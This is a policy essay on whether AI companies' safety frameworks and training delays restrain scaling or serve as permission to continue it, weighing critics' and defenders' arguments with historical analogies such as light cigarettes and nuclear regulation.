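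As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

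A short delay can still be useful if the company fixes a specific weakness in that time, as OpenAI did with its network. It helps much less if the safety problem will take years to solve, as Lifland believes it will. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would limit the research itself instead of making each model pass a test.

Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, but he wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. In February, Anthropic dropped its own promise to stop in those circumstances, so its chief executive is now asking the government to impose on every developer a condition that his company would not accept alone. This is consistent with the company's argument about collective action, and a law would also give the decision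 to someone independent of the developer.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In October, Anthropic said it planned to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the policy includes specific stop conditions, outsiders could at least check whether Anthropic follows them.

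## The argument that AI frameworks serve as permission to keep scaling

Critics of the AI companies' safety frameworks seldom set out their charge step by step. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. The frameworks reassure people who could restrain scaling.
2. Without that reassurance, stronger restraint was a real possibility.
3. The frameworks themselves do little to restrain scaling.
4. The extra scaling adds more to aggregate risk than the safeguards take away.

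If the first three are true, the frameworks are an enabling regime. The critics need the fourth to show that they do harm.

### What the critics said

The campaign group Control AI formed in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that AI companies' policies only appear cautious and would let the companies scale "without limits or guardrails".

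Miotti and Wasil (2023) made the group's longer case in *Taking control*. They argued that the policies reverse the usual burden of proof, because a company may carry on until somebody shows that its model is dangerous. They added that nobody had a complete list of dangers to test for, or safeguards that would reliably work on a model that failed the tests. They wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train any one model at roughly the scale of ChatGPT. They also quoted the physicist Max Tegmark, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like a phrase from the lobbying firm that coined "clean coal".

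Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, complained that year about people who privately wanted AI development to stop but publicly backed something milder. He thought this made it harder to organize a stop.

Siméon Campos, who worked on technical standards for AI, compared the policies with risk management in older industries. He objected that Anthropic called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one chance in 10 or one in 1,000. He also disliked the name "scaling policy" because it presupposes the outcome of safety tests that no one has run yet, and he suggested "voluntary safety commitments" instead. He most sharply criticized what he called the white knight clause, which lets a company race ahead if it believes its competitors are more dangerous, as every company does.

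In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence to end in disaster, published *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five companies' frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer. They argue that the companies treat test results as facts about their models. Google DeepMind, for example, promised safeguards for models "reaching" a threshold, when it could only promise them for models that its tests had flagged. The companies also list the risks they have thought of instead of estimating the total risk. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest estimate would frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist.

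### Who is reassured?

Supporters of the frameworks also take the first premise seriously. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judges the frameworks good on balance, but warns that companies that look safety-conscious could make government action seem less urgent.

The Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study of the worst possible reactor accident, which alarmed far more people than it reassured, may be a closer precedent for AI frameworks than light cigarettes. Light cigarettes are the more obvious comparison because many smokers chose them to protect their health, but the tobacco companies denied that any cigarette caused disease, whereas AI executives have talked openly about catastrophe. Miotti and Wasil cite an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of disaster on the scale of civilization, and AI frameworks list some of the ways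 it could happen.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who promoted the frameworks, replied similarly in 2023. He argued that they would legitimize the idea that AI may need serious precautions and would give regulators existing practices to build on.

Governments' later actions support Christiano more than his critics. The 2023 summit's communiqué did not endorse scaling policies, and the British prime minister avoided the term even when asked directly. Control AI takes credit for both, but whoever deserves the credit, the most important audience that autumn remained unconvinced. California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that require frameworks or something similar. Amodei also notes that after Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators, a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

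Still, reassurance may have affected how officials chose to regulate, even if it didn't persuade them to forgo regulation. The California and New York laws mostly hold companies to their own policies, much as judges in Lauren Edelman's research deferred to employers' own procedures.

Employees can also restrain a company by refusing to work for it. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better behaviour. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which comes close to describing an enabling regime that he runs himself. But he also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. If those were mostly other AI companies, Anthropic's reputation affected which AI company people joined more than whether they worked on AI.

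Investors don't seem to see safety measures as much of a threat. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week training delay. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising a record $81 billion, so the price could have jumped for other reasons.

### Was stronger restraint possible?

Miotti and Wasil cite 2023 polls in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 74% wanted policy to prevent AI from reaching "superhuman capabilities". But a poll doesn't measure what people would give up to get these outcomes, and most voters did not choose their representatives based on this issue.

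The most serious weakness in the comparison with Asilomar is that the AI frameworks of 2023 did not end a halt, because nobody had stopped scaling. Scientists, and later the city of Cambridge, had halted recombinant DNA experiments before agreement on safety rules removed the reason to. Anyone who wanted to halt AI scaling still had to persuade companies and governments to do so.

The comparison fits OpenAI's pause of September 2026 somewhat better, because work resumed once the company had tightened its containment. But OpenAI's own managers called and ended the pause, so they did not have to convince an outside body such as a city council.

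Christiano thought that if the world were united on reducing catastrophic risk, a long and well-enforced global pause would reduce it further than any framework. He doubted that governments would agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. A pause only in the West might backfire by moving development to places with weaker rules, or by letting unused hardware pile up and speed up a later race. He had mostly seen people propose frameworks where the likely alternative was less action. Critics replied that the public would hear only that responsible scaling was safe and never learn that a leading supporter considered a global pause safer in principle.

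Competition is the other common reply to the second premise. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible as well as undesirable. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

If competition is that strong, the frameworks probably didn't cause much of the scaling. But they can't have prevented much of it either, since the same pressure would push a company to weaken its framework when the framework put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for dropping its commitment to pause. Defenders who rely on competition to answer the second premise therefore concede much of the third.

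Competition can also be overcome. The United States and the Soviet Union were fiercer rivals than any two AI companies when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. But the agreement took nearly five years of talks and exempted the underground tests that their generals wanted to keep.

A more plausible version of the second premise is that the frameworks may have delayed serious discussion of how fast AI should advance, even if no government would have stopped scaling in 2023. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that he had become convinced over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Critics had said something similar in 2023. Whether the frameworks delayed the discussion depends on whether anybody would have listened then, when the models were much weaker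 and the danger was harder to demonstrate.

### How much do the frameworks restrain?

Some of the early criticism was too harsh. Miotti and Wasil wrote that companies did not have to say what they would do after finding a dangerous model, but Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause scaling if its safeguards fell behind. Later revisions to the policy made the criticism fairer. Collman and colleagues noticed that by March 2025 Anthropic had removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In February 2026 it also dropped the general commitment to pause, for a reason close to Campos's white knight clause.

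Scaling has not slowed. According to Ortutay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Progress might have been even faster without the frameworks, but the pauses of 2026 were short, and Lifland expects even Anthropic's training delay to make little difference.

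Low-tar cigarettes raise the harder question of whether capability evaluations measure the danger at all. Smoking machines measured the least tar a smoker was likely to get, and most smokers got more. Collman and colleagues similarly argue that an evaluation shows the minimum a model can do, and that treating the result as a maximum is a mistake. Users may later find better ways to prompt the model, give it more computing time, or connect it to new tools.

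A developer could also meet a limit without achieving its purpose, as cigarette makers did with filter holes that lowered tar readings. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

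The comparison with cigarettes fails in two ways. First, the official tar test gave no warning that smokers were taking in more tar than the machine did, whereas AI evaluations have led companies to add safeguards, as with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's early framework also committed the company to testing versions of its models specially trained to bring out dangerous abilities, which is roughly like setting the smoking machine to puff as hard as the heaviest smoker. The second difference is more worrying, because researchers eventually caught the error in the tar readings by counting cancers, but if an AI evaluation misses an ability that could cause a catastrophe, there may be no run of smaller harms to reveal the mistake.

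Defenders say weak rules can be a start. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described scaling policies as pauses done right, because they specify in advance when a company should stop and what would let it resume. Campos was sceptical of promises to raise standards later. He asked for an example from any industry of safety rules that improved substantially within about five years, and could think only of aviation, where improvement took decades and many crashes.

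A permissive regime can become a constraining one. Within about five years of signing the Montreal Protocol, governments had replaced a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a near-total phase-out in rich countries. Nuclear licensing also tightened within a few years, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and the emergency cooling hearings.

However, the companies in both cases could not rewrite the rules themselves. CFC makers answered to governments, and reactor owners answered to courts and a regulator. AI companies can revise their own frameworks, and Anthropic has loosened the stop condition in its framework.

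Opponents of reactors also had time to act. A plant took years to build and could not move, so a county or a court could intervene before it opened. A developer can train a model in months and copy it in hours. In American nuclear regulation, about 17 years passed between the 1954 Act and Calvert Cliffs, whereas some of the experts whom Miotti and Wasil cite in 2023 feared extreme dangers from AI within two to five years. Defenders of the early frameworks expected many more chances to legislate as AI grew in importance, and so far those chances have come.

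### Does the extra scaling outweigh the safeguards?

The answer to the fourth premise depends on the second. Suppose there was a chance p of strong restraint, which would have prevented a share c of all scaling, and that the frameworks removed that chance entirely. Suppose also that the safeguards cut the risk per unit of scaling by a share s. If risk is proportional to the amount of scaling, expected harm would have been 1 − pc without the frameworks, and is 1 − s with them. The frameworks therefore raise it only if

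s < p × c.

For instance, if there had been a 30% chance of rules that would have halved scaling, the safeguards would need to cut risk by only 15% to compensate.

Christiano guessed in 2023 that very good policies, well implemented through international regulation, could reduce risk tenfold, which would make s 90%. The fourth premise would then be false unless the frameworks had prevented an almost total ban on scaling that was otherwise almost certain. A sceptic who debated the figure with him thought a 1.25-fold reduction more likely even with such regulation, which would make s 20%. To match that, the frameworks would need to have prevented only a 40% chance of rules that halved scaling. For companies' voluntary frameworks, s could be lower still.

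The assumption that risk is proportional to scaling is also doubtful. The hundredth reactor was about as dangerous as the ninety-ninth, but companies scale AI to make each model more capable than the last. If most of the danger lies in the most capable models, a framework that lets development go slightly further could do much more harm than the formula predicts. Safeguards would also matter most on those models, and nobody has been able to test whether they work there.

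Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates of total risk, the reliability of their safeguards, and the risk they are willing to accept. This would at least show what the companies believe. Mowshowitz (2026) asked for much the same thing in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, when he complained that Amodei asserts that AI can turn out well more than he argues for it. But critics should be careful about asking for numbers, because nuclear regulators publicized theirs selectively, and an invented figure for AI risk could reassure people more effectively than the word "unlikely".

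The benefits of scaling also matter. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a delay in scaling would lead to preventable deaths, as slow drug approval does. The fourth premise concerns only risk, so a critic who established it would still have to show that the benefits did not justify the added risk.

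### Observations that would tell the readings apart

Both sides expect more powerful AI models, so the arrival of those models would not settle the dispute. Observing what AI developers do when safety becomes expensive would help more.

| What to watch | If frameworks are permission | If they lead to stricter rules | The record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold | The company redefines the threshold or proceeds on a weak argument | The company stops until its safeguards are ready | OpenAI paused some work as Astra approached its highest cyber threshold, but later released an updated version |
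| A competitor catches up | The company loosens its commitments | Commitments hold, or all companies tighten together | Anthropic loosened its stop condition before this had happened |
| Legislators act | They adopt the companies' policies and add little | They add an independent judge with power to refuse | American states did the former; the EU can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Companies lobby | They ask for rules that match what they already do | They ask for rules that could stop them | Anthropic's record points both ways |

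In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). A company that wanted only permission to keep scaling would have little reason to ask for that. In October, however, a leak revealed that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress. The bill would have required the government to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which safety advocates said would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said it would revise the bill, and the new version should show more clearly what kind of law the company wants.

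Private documents would be better evidence than public statements, as tobacco companies' files were in the case of light cigarettes. The critics' argument would be stronger if AI companies' internal plans or presentations to investors described the frameworks as a way to avoid stricter rules, and weaker if managers had budgeted for long pauses.

An early test of this argument comes in January 2027, when Anthropic is due to start training its next model. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Starting on time would be weak evidence for the argument, since the safety work might be finished. An extension while OpenAI and Google kept training would be hard to explain if the frameworks served only as permission to keep scaling.
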